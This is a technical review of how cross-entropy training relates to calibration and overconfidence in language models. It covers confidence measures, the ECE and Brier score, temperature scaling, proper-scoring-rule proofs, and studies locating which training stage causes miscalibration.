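# Cross-entropy, overconfidence and the tuning of calibration losses in language models

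## Background: token probabilities, calibration and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its probabilities imply, and underconfident if it is right more often.

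Calibration matters most when a model's probabilities are used to make decisions. Software built on a language model can use them to decide whether to accept an answer, send the question to a stronger model or call in a person, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. This fails when the model is overconfident, because its wrong answers pass the confidence threshold along with its right ones. Overconfidence is often blamed on cross-entropy, the loss used to train nearly all language models. Judging that explanation, or any proposed remedy, requires knowing what the loss computes and what calibration metrics measure.

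### From logits to a loss

The last layer of the network produces one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the vocabulary reduced to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

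The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four has no effect. Doubling all four doubles the differences, which raises the probability of *all* from 0.44 to 0.59 but leaves the ranking of the words the same. A model's confidence can therefore change a lot without changing which token it ranks first.

The cross-entropy loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with *all*, the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. If it continues with *that*, the loss is −ln 0.08 = 2.53. The loss is 0 when the right token has probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The other tokens' probabilities do not appear in the formula, but they affect the loss because the softmax makes all the probabilities sum to 1, so a higher probability on other tokens leaves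 less for the right one. Training repeatedly averages this loss over a batch of text and adjusts the network's weights to lower it.

### Three things called confidence

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the definition that work on language models usually cites. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, predictions made with confidence p are correct with probability p. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so a single wrong answer at confidence 0.8 doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated.

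The definition does not settle what the confidence of a language model is, and the literature uses the word for at least three quantities.

The most direct measure of a language model's confidence is the **probability** the softmax assigns to a token. To check whether these probabilities are calibrated, one takes text the model has not trained on, finds the positions where its top-ranked token had a probability of about 0.8, and counts how often that token came next.

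Users usually care about the probability of an answer, while a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. In a multiple-choice test these are nearly the same, because the answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put the lettered options into the prompt and read off the probability of each letter. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, divide each letter's probability by the sum for A to D. If the letters get 0.50, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the sum is 0.80 and the confidence in A is 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63.

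Calibration is harder to measure for free-form answers. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers score low simply because they are long. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this doesn't account for paraphrases. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, yet the probability is split between them. For this reason, Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibrated probabilities when the prompt doesn't list the answer options.

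One way around this is to sample many answers and count how often each meaning occurs. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) draws 50 answers per question and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.70.

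The count is accurate only if the answers are grouped correctly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, and so measured uncertainty about a date on which the samples agreed. A high share also shows only that the samples agree. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in all 50 samples and get a confidence of 1.00 on a wrong answer. Detecting this calibration failure requires checking the answers against the truth, because sampling more answers will not reveal it.

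The third quantity is a **percentage the model states in words**, as when a prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is correct. It is useful because companies that sell models through an interface often restrict access to token probabilities, while anyone can ask the model for a percentage. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 commercial models from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 for such percentages.

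A model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in the confidence it states, or the reverse, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Even when only token probabilities are measured, the result can depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models answer questions from four datasets, then measured the geometric mean probability of the same answer tokens after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also asked for a stated probability. The probabilities after the bare question were below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, while those after the original prompt were above it in all 20. The same models, giving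 the same answers, could therefore appear underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt, so a claim that a model is calibrated means little unless it specifies the prompt used.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, raise a more basic objection to reading token probabilities as the chances of events. Their example is a coin biased towards heads. A model that imitates text will write "heads" as often as people write it in such contexts, while a model that aims to guess right should put all its probability on heads. Neither model is meant to report the coin's odds, so Wagner and Abend conclude that the sound method is to have the model state them explicitly. Their argument shows that token probabilities aren't guaranteed to match the frequency of events, but the two may still match on a given set of questions, and this can be measured. Multiple choice is the most favorable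 case, because answering by letter removes the problem of wording and each question has one correct option.

From here on, confidence means the probability a model assigns to its top-ranked token or answer. It excludes any percentage the model states in its output. Such a percentage is generated text, and the remedies discussed here, which adjust the loss or the logits, do not act on it directly.

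### Measuring the gap

Confidence is a continuous quantity, and in any finite test almost no two answers share exactly the same value. The usual workaround is to sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

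where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N the number in all.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.95, and 48 of those answers are right. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.60, and 22 are right. Accuracy is 48/60 = 0.80 in the first group, 0.15 below confidence, and 22/40 = 0.55 in the second, 0.05 below confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the questions, which is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

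Because the ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show the direction of the error. Here both groups are overconfident, and average confidence (0.81) exceeds overall accuracy (0.70) by 0.11, the same as the ECE. If 26 of the 40 had been right instead of 22, the second group would have been underconfident by 0.05. The ECE would still be 0.11, but the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy would shrink to 0.07. A reliability diagram shows the direction for each group by plotting accuracy against confidence; points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The ECE also depends on how answers are binned. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each of ten bins. The two methods can give different values for the same model.

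Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is cross-entropy computed on test questions. Both are proper scoring rules, so reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss.

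On the hundred answers above, the Brier score is 0.21 and the log loss (scoring only right against wrong) is 0.66. Replacing the two confidences with the observed frequencies, 0.80 and 0.55, reduces the ECE to zero. The Brier score falls only to 0.195 and the log loss to 0.58, because the confidences still don't fully separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibration is not accuracy

A model can have an ECE of zero even if it does no better than chance. Xiao and colleagues describe a model that gives each of four options 25% whatever the question. If the correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, any letter it picks will be right a quarter of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give a subtler example, in which a model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is also zero, and it may be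 a useful model, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

The Brier score does penalize ignorance, but it also needs careful interpretation. The 25% model scores 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as a baseline. Five of their 15 models scored worse. The model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time also scores worse, at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, despite perfect calibration and far higher accuracy. This happens because each model is scored on how well it predicts its own successes, and the failures of a model that is nearly always guessing are easy to predict.

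A safer threshold is a Brier score of 0.25, the highest expected score a perfectly calibrated model can get. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so it must be badly calibrated. We couldn't tell from a score of 0.20 alone whether a model was well calibrated. The paper's finding that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated is also weaker than it looks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, and its Brier score of 0.103 equals, to three decimals, that of Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper considers the best calibrated.

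### Stages of training, and two places to intervene

A finished chat model has been through several kinds of training, and they do not all use the same loss.

- **Base training** (or pretraining) fits the network to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, using cross-entropy.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) continues with cross-entropy on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses.
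- **Preference optimisation** uses pairs of responses of which one is marked as better, and makes the better one more probable, either by way of a learned reward model (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or directly from the pairs (direct preference optimisation, DPO).
- **Reinforcement learning** with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforces the attempts that pass.

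Everything after base training is called post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) summarises as these last three methods. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through the whole sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes base training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with two shorter rounds on selected data, and then SFT, DPO and RLVR. The institute released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each stage, so anyone can measure calibration before and after each step.

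Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models and model families, among them GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found that none includes a calibration figure, so outsiders may have to measure calibration themselves.

Someone who measures an ECE of 0.11 can try to reduce it during training or afterwards. The first approach adds a term that rewards calibration to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ, and trains the model on the sum. This requires access to the model's weights, a training run and a value for λ. The second approach, temperature scaling, leaves the network unchanged and divides all its logits by a single number fitted on held-out questions. It takes so little compute that any added loss term should outperform it to be worth using. Xiao and colleagues, who built an ECE term into fine-tuning, used temperature scaling as their main baseline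 because earlier studies of language models had repeatedly found it the most effective method.

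## What cross-entropy rewards: confidence or honest probabilities

Adding a calibration term to the loss makes the most sense if cross-entropy pushes models towards overconfidence. The argument that it does starts from the loss on a single token.

### The incentive to raise confidence

The loss on an observed token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Greater confidence in the token always lowers the loss, which reaches zero only at p = 1. Raising p from 0.70 to 0.90 cuts the loss from 0.36 to 0.11, and raising it to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01.

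The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each logit, leads to the same conclusion. With the softmax written out, the loss is ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y, where y is the observed token. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives:

∂loss/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other token. In the earlier four-word example, if the text continues with *all*, which had a probability of 0.44, its gradient is −0.56. The gradients on the other three words equal their probabilities: 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the logit of *all* and lowers the other three. At a probability of 0.99 the gradient on the observed token is still −0.01. It never reaches zero, because the softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only if the logits are infinite.

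The argument is most convincing for a model that already ranks the right token first in every training example. Doubling all its logits lowers the loss on every example, even though it has no mistakes left to correct. Guo and colleagues explained the overconfidence of image classifiers similarly, noting that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. They don't claim to have shown causation, but their experiments fit this explanation. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights (and therefore logits) small. Calibration kept improving as the penalty increased well past the value that gave the best accuracy.

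### What changes when the outcome varies

All of this concerns a token that has already appeared. A model has to give its probabilities beforehand, and the same context can continue in more than one way. Suppose that token A follows a certain context 70% of the time and token B follows it 30% of the time. The expected loss is then a weighted average of two losses:

| Stated probability of A | Loss if A follows | Loss if B follows | Expected loss |
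|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

Raising the stated probability of A from 0.70 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.35 when A follows and raises it by 3.40 when B does. The expected loss at 0.99 is twice that of a model that gives the two tokens equal probability. If q is the stated probability of A, the expected gradient on A's logit is 0.7(q − 1) + 0.3q = q − 0.7. This is zero at 0.70 and positive above it, so gradient descent lowers q whenever it is above 0.70.

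This holds for any number of tokens and any true probabilities, which is what it means for cross-entropy to be a proper scoring rule. To prove it, let pᵢ be the true probabilities and qᵢ the stated ones. The expected loss is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Stating the true probabilities would give −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, so the cost of stating something else is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

We need to show that this cost is never negative. The logarithm satisfies ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = qᵢ / pᵢ and summing over the tokens that can occur gives

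Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ (qᵢ / pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − 1 ≤ 0

The left-hand side is the extra loss with its sign reversed, so the extra loss is at least zero, and it is exactly zero only if every qᵢ equals pᵢ. Statisticians call this extra loss the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The rest of the loss is the entropy of the true distribution, 0.611 in the example, which no model can remove. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) use this decomposition to argue that training with cross-entropy promotes calibration, provided the training data are representative of the task.

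Some losses reward overconfidence. If the loss on the observed token were 1 − p, its expected value in the example would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A model trained on this loss should learn to assign probability 1 to an outcome that occurs 70% of the time. Both this loss and cross-entropy fall as p rises, so that property alone can't show that a loss encourages overconfidence.

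### Ten examples that the model can or cannot tell apart

Both calculations are correct, and which one describes training depends on what the model can distinguish. Suppose the context occurs ten times in the training data, followed by A seven times and by B three times. If the model computes the same logits all ten times, the gradients on A's logit add up to 7(q − 1) + 3q = 10q − 7. This sum is zero at q = 0.7, although none of the ten gradients is zero.

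Now suppose the model can tell the ten occurrences apart, perhaps because the preceding paragraphs differ. It can then give each occurrence its own logits. Training pushes the probability of A towards 1 for seven occurrences and the probability of B towards 1 for the other three, so the average training loss falls towards zero instead of stopping at 0.611.

That is an improvement if the differences between the paragraphs predict the next token, because the model has then learned something and probabilities near 1 are right. If the differences are coincidental, the model has memorised the examples. Suppose that on new text it gives a probability of 0.99 to A in 70% of cases and to B in the rest, regardless of which token follows. It will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time at a confidence of 0.99. Its expected loss will be 1.94, about three times that of a model that always gives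 A a probability of 0.70.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, studied where gradient descent leads in a simplified model. Each context has a fixed vector, and training adjusts only the matrix that turns these vectors into logits. The same context can recur with different continuations, as when "She is excellent at her role as a" precedes *doctor*, *lawyer* or *mother*. The training loss can't go below the entropy of the observed continuations. To reach that bound, the model would have to match how often each token followed each context, which means giving zero probability to tokens that never did. Finite logits can't produce a probability of zero, so the loss always stays above the bound.

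The loss can get arbitrarily close to the bound if the model can match those frequencies and the data are separable. The data are separable if some change to the matrix raises the logits of all observed tokens above those of all unobserved tokens, in every context, without altering the differences among the observed ones. Repeating the change shrinks the probabilities of unobserved tokens exponentially. Thrampoulidis proves that, under these conditions, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, while the differences between the logits of observed tokens settle at finite values. In the example with seven As and three Bs, A's logit ends up ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 above B's, which gives A 70% and B 30% however long training lasts.

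Growing logits are therefore a sign of overconfidence when a context has only one observed continuation, but not in general. In that case, no other observed token keeps the continuation's probability below 1. Image classification is normally like this, with one label per image. Thrampoulidis considers a text dataset made up entirely of such contexts practically impossible, but individual cases are easy to find, since a passage of a thousand tokens seldom recurs word for word. A context that occurs only a few times can also have a single observed continuation by chance. If A follows a context 70% of the time and the context occurs three times, there is a 34% chance that A follows all three times, and a model that fits those examples perfectly will then give A a probability of 1.

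It is unclear how far the theorem applies to real language models. Thrampoulidis shows that the data are separable if the vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. But base training covers trillions of tokens, and a model's vectors have only thousands of dimensions. A nonlinear network can partly make up for this shortfall with its other parameters.

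In practice, the symptom is a training loss that keeps falling while the loss on held-out data rises. Guo and colleagues recorded this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. After the 250th pass through the training data, the test loss began to climb, yet the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network made fewer mistakes, but each added more to the loss. To see how this can happen, suppose a classifier is right 71% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.71. Its log loss, calculated only on whether each answer is right or wrong, is 0.60. If it improves to 73% but states 0.95, its log loss rises to 0.85. Someone who chooses when to stop training by accuracy alone would keep the second version.

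Large language models usually train on most of their text only once. The loss on each new batch is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh text, and memorising earlier batches doesn't help. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) offers this as a reason why language models can be better calibrated than the image classifiers of 2017, which were trained to fit small datasets perfectly.

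### When no temperature can lower the loss

No model matches the true probabilities, even on fresh text, and the proof that cross-entropy is proper doesn't establish how well calibrated an imperfect model will be. It is more useful to test whether some simple correction to the model's outputs would lower its loss on held-out data. The simplest correction is to divide all the logits by a temperature T.

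The algebra is easier with β = 1/T. The average held-out loss is the average of ln Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ) − βz_y, and its derivative with respect to β is

average of [Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − z_y]

where the pⱼ are the model's probabilities at that temperature. The sum Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ is the logit we would see on average if the next token were drawn from the model's own distribution, while z_y is the logit of the token that actually came next. The second derivative is the average variance of the logits under the model's probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the loss curve has a single valley, and the model is at the bottom of it when the derivative at β = 1 is zero. No temperature can improve the model, then, exactly when the average expected logit equals the average observed logit. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, derives the same condition as a way to estimate the temperature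 of a text.

If the expected logits are higher on average, the model is overconfident in this overall sense, and a temperature above 1 will lower its loss. The condition also has a more intuitive form. At T = 1 each logit equals the logarithm of its token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token in that context, so the constants cancel. The condition becomes

average loss on the observed tokens = average entropy of the predictions

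The entropy of a prediction is the average loss the model would incur if its probabilities were right. A model that assigns 0.90 to A and 0.10 to B has an entropy of 0.325. If A follows only 70% of the time, its average loss is 0.765, more than twice the entropy. A temperature of ln 9 / ln(7/3) = 2.59 lowers the probability of A to 0.70, and the entropy and average loss are then both 0.611.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a related equality, between the entropy of text that the model generates and its log loss on human text. Here too, entropy below the log loss indicates overconfidence. They found that the entropy of base models starts close to the log loss and then rises above it as the generated text gets longer. A model could satisfy the next-token condition on human text and still become steadily less certain in its own long outputs,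 because it has to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

When Mikhaylovskiy fitted temperatures for Qwen3 14B Base on nine collections of text, the averages ranged from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes and news. The model, which Mikhaylovskiy ran in a compressed 4-bit version, was probably slightly overconfident about jokes and slightly underconfident about code. Mikhaylovskiy suggests instead that jokes need a flatter distribution than code, but that doesn't explain the difference, because a calibrated model would already give flatter probabilities when reading jokes, and its fitted temperature would be 1 for every kind of text.

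A model can satisfy the temperature condition and still be badly calibrated. For example, on a test with two options per question, a model might answer half the questions with 0.90 confidence and get 85% of them right, and answer the other half with 0.60 confidence and get 87% right. It is then overconfident by 0.05 on the first half and underconfident by 0.27 on the second. The condition weights each gap by the difference between the two logits, which is 2.20 for the first half and 0.41 for the second. Both products are about 0.11, and they cancel because the gaps have opposite signs. The ECE is 0.16, yet changing the temperature would not lower the loss appreciably.

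### Calibration as the absence of an easy correction

A correction that treated the two confidence levels separately would help this model. More generally, Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model predicting yes/no outcomes is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its stated probabilities can lower its expected loss. This is true for cross-entropy and every other strictly proper loss, meaning one that only the true probabilities minimise.

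Suppose the model is calibrated, and take all the cases in which it states a probability v. The outcome occurs in a fraction v of them, so no other number would have a lower expected loss, because the loss is proper. If the model isn't calibrated, there are cases in which it states v but the outcome occurs with some other frequency r, and replacing v with r lowers the expected loss.

A model is *locally loss-optimal* for a family of corrections if no correction in that family can reduce its loss. The definition is local because it compares the model only with corrected versions of itself, so even a model that gives each of four options 25% can meet it.

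Real models are never exactly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also ask how large the possible gain can be. They define the *post-processing gap* as the most that a correction can save, and allow only corrections that vary smoothly with the stated probability. They measure miscalibration with the smooth calibration error, a relative of the ECE that needs no bins. For squared loss, the two quantities bound each other:

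(calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × calibration error

A small calibration error therefore guarantees that there is little left to gain. This guarantee fails for cross-entropy, as a simple counterexample in the paper shows. Two kinds of input are equally common, and the outcome occurs for 10% of one and 90% of the other. The model assigns them probabilities of ε and 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. As ε shrinks, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05 (and the ECE 0.10), but the loss grows without limit because one case in ten contradicts a near-certain prediction. Correcting the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 would lower the loss to 0.325. The reduction is 0.14 when ε is 0.01 and 0.60 when ε is 0.0001, although the ECE is nearly the same in both cases.

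This matters when comparing calibration metrics, since two models with nearly the same ECE can differ greatly in log loss. It also counts against the idea that cross-entropy favors extreme confidence, because on new data extreme confidence is what it punishes most. Błasiok and colleagues recover a two-sided bound by applying the corrections to logits and limiting each shift to 4 units. With a matching definition of calibration error, which is never smaller than the ordinary smooth calibration error, the bound becomes

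2 × (calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 4 × calibration error

For instance, if no such correction can lower the loss by more than 0.02, the calibration error is at most 0.10. The guarantee is loose, since a reduction that small would be easy to overlook in a training run.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the equivalence to language models, and their proof uses the same gradient as the incentive argument. Suppose a correction adds an amount wᵢ to the logit of each token i, where wᵢ can depend on the context and on the model's probabilities. As the correction is introduced gradually, the held-out loss initially changes at the rate

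average of Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)wᵢ

If this average isn't zero, a small step in one direction or the other lowers the loss. If it is zero, no step of any size does, because the loss is convex in the logits. Each kind of correction thus has its own condition:

- Setting wᵢ equal to the logit zᵢ gives the temperature condition.
- Setting w to 1 for a single token and 0 for the rest requires the token's average predicted probability to match its frequency.
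- Shifting only the top-ranked answer, by an amount that can be any function of the model's confidence, requires accuracy to equal confidence at every level. This is the definition of calibration.

Calibration only requires certain averages of p − y to be zero, which is compatible with the incentive argument's correct premise that p − y is never zero on a single example.

None of this proves that training produces locally optimal models. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its preferred answer on those questions, and they argue that training shouldn't miss such "easy wins". This is plausible for large networks but remains an assumption. The best formal support is a theorem about finding the lowest loss among networks slightly larger than those needed to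 express the correction, and real training may not find that minimum. The model also has to be locally optimal on the questions being tested, not just on the training text as a whole, because errors on trivia questions could cancel out errors elsewhere.

When an answer is longer than one token, a model must start adjusting probabilities at the first token to make its preferred answer less likely, so it also needs some estimate of which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment is simple to compute if the model has this estimate. They expect it to be available for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", but much less so for a problem that takes many steps of reasoning.

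A model may also fail to make a simple correction that would lower its loss because it can't express that correction. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, a simple classifier trained with cross-entropy. One class is spread evenly over the numbers from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, so the true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly calibrated. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss, because it ignores the input. When a model can't be both informative and calibrated, minimizing cross-entropy may therefore worsen its calibration. Deep networks face this problem less often, since a few extra layers can represent most simple corrections.

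### Calibrated models that make false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to one very coarse correction. They consider whole responses, and pick out those to which the model gives a probability above a fixed threshold. Suppose these responses make up 60% of what the model would generate but only 50% of the training distribution. We can multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale everything to add up to 1. If P̂ is the model's share and P the training distribution's share, the loss changes by

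ln(1 + (s − 1)P̂) − P ln s

and the slope at s = 1 is P̂ − P, or 0.10 here. The slope is positive, so reducing s slightly lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues call the size of this slope δ. They conclude that δ should be small after base training, as long as the network can approximate such a rescaling, since otherwise the loss would not be at a local minimum.

A small δ is a much weaker property than a small ECE, because it compares the two shares at only one threshold. A model that gave every possible response the same probability would have a δ of zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper he co-wrote, Vempala describes this kind of calibration as a weak form of accuracy.

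Even so, a small δ is enough to imply that the model makes errors. Let a model's misclassification rate be how often its probabilities, compared with the threshold, fail to separate valid responses from plausible errors in an even mixture of the two. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses / plausible errors) − δ

where the fraction compares the number of valid responses with the number of plausible errors. Birthdays are their main example, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If the training data don't reveal a person's birthday, the model can't separate the right date from the others, so the misclassification rate is high while the other two terms are small. For facts with no learnable pattern, they estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays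 wrong.

A confidently worded falsehood isn't evidence that a model is overconfident. A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365, which is as calibrated as it can be. When it generates text, it still has to pick a date, and the sentence will read like a statement of fact. Improving calibration wouldn't prevent this. By the inequality, a model that never made such errors would need a large δ, for example because it answered "I don't know" far more often than that answer appears in its training text.

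### When the claim is true

How much confidence cross-entropy rewards depends on which training examples the model treats alike. Within each such group, the loss rewards raising a token's probability until it equals the token's share of the group, and penalises anything higher. "Cross-entropy rewards overconfidence" is therefore true exactly when that share is larger than the token's frequency in new text of the same kind. (Real networks don't sort contexts into clean groups, because changing the logits in one context also changes them in others, so this is an idealisation.)

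In the extreme case, a group contains only one example, so the observed token's share is 100% and the loss rewards certainty, whatever the token's true frequency. Training repeatedly on a small dataset moves a model towards this case, because the model has time to learn the details that distinguish one example from the next. The share can also be too high by chance when a context is rare, or because the training text differs systematically from the questions the model will face. If people repeat a misconception in 95% of the passages that discuss it, a model that reproduces this frequency is calibrated on those passages but badly overconfident when it answers questions.

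Cross-entropy does little to reward overconfidence about similar text during base training, because the model trains on a large body of text and sees most of it only once. It rewards overconfidence much more during fine-tuning, when the model makes several passes over a few thousand examples. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning usually optimise other objectives, which the proof that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule doesn't cover, so overconfidence that appears during those stages can't be attributed to cross-entropy.

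## Finding the training stage that makes a model overconfident

The stage that made a model overconfident can be found by testing the checkpoints saved before and after each stage on the same held-out questions, and recording accuracy and average confidence as well as ECE. For example, a base model might have an average confidence of 0.71 and an accuracy of 0.70, changing to 0.75 and 0.73 after SFT, then 0.92 and 0.74 after DPO. Nearly all the overconfidence appeared during DPO, so changing the SFT loss would target the wrong stage.

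The prompt has to stay the same too, but base models haven't been trained to use the chat format that later versions use. Nakkiran and colleagues put five solved examples in every prompt so that base and chat models would answer in the same style.

For a stage that uses cross-entropy, it is also useful to check whether the training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out data from the same source rises, which is the sign of memorisation described earlier. If both losses are falling but the model is still overconfident on the questions that matter, either those questions differ from the training data or the overconfidence came from an earlier stage.

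### Base models

The best evidence on base models comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They used two datasets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that had the most common meaning. Nearly all the base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or a sentence. The more accurate models were no better calibrated than the rest.

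The result changed when base models wrote out their reasoning first. They became underconfident on the mathematics problems, partly because this method scores only the most common answer and uses its share of the attempts as the confidence. If a model reaches the right answer in 35 of 50 attempts and gives various wrong answers in the other 15, its confidence is 0.70, but its most common answer is right. If that happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100%. Chat models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Someone who let the chat model reason but made the base model answer directly could therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

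Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that written reasoning would hurt calibration, because a model can't adjust the probability of its final answer from the first token if it doesn't yet know what that answer will be. They tested the idea on Qwen2.5 base models by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. The adapter saw only a GSM8K question and had to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers. The more accurate its predictions were, the better calibrated the model was. The check doesn't need labelled questions, so it could warn of poor calibration where they are scarce, although the evidence for it is a correlation on one dataset and one model family.

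Base models are better calibrated than many image classifiers, although both are trained with cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from when training stops. Developers of language models watch the held-out loss and stop before it rises. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate, and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse, as happened with the CIFAR-100 network described earlier. This fits the theory that a model is calibrated when no simple correction would lower its held-out loss. However, it only explains existing results. A direct test would be to train a language model past the point where its held-out loss starts to rise.

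Good calibration on these datasets also doesn't extend to every kind of question. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be less well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its correct answers differ systematically from what people write.

### Entropy drift in long outputs

Base models have a separate problem when they generate long texts. Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of the models' predictions rises as they generate more text, whereas their log loss on human text stays level or falls slightly.

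Cao and colleagues measured this in base models of 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 passages from Wikipedia, short stories or solutions to programming problems, for up to 1,024 tokens. They then calculated the gap between the average entropy per generated token and the average log loss on the human continuation. Larger models had smaller gaps. For prose, the gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have a gap only 11% smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the gap.

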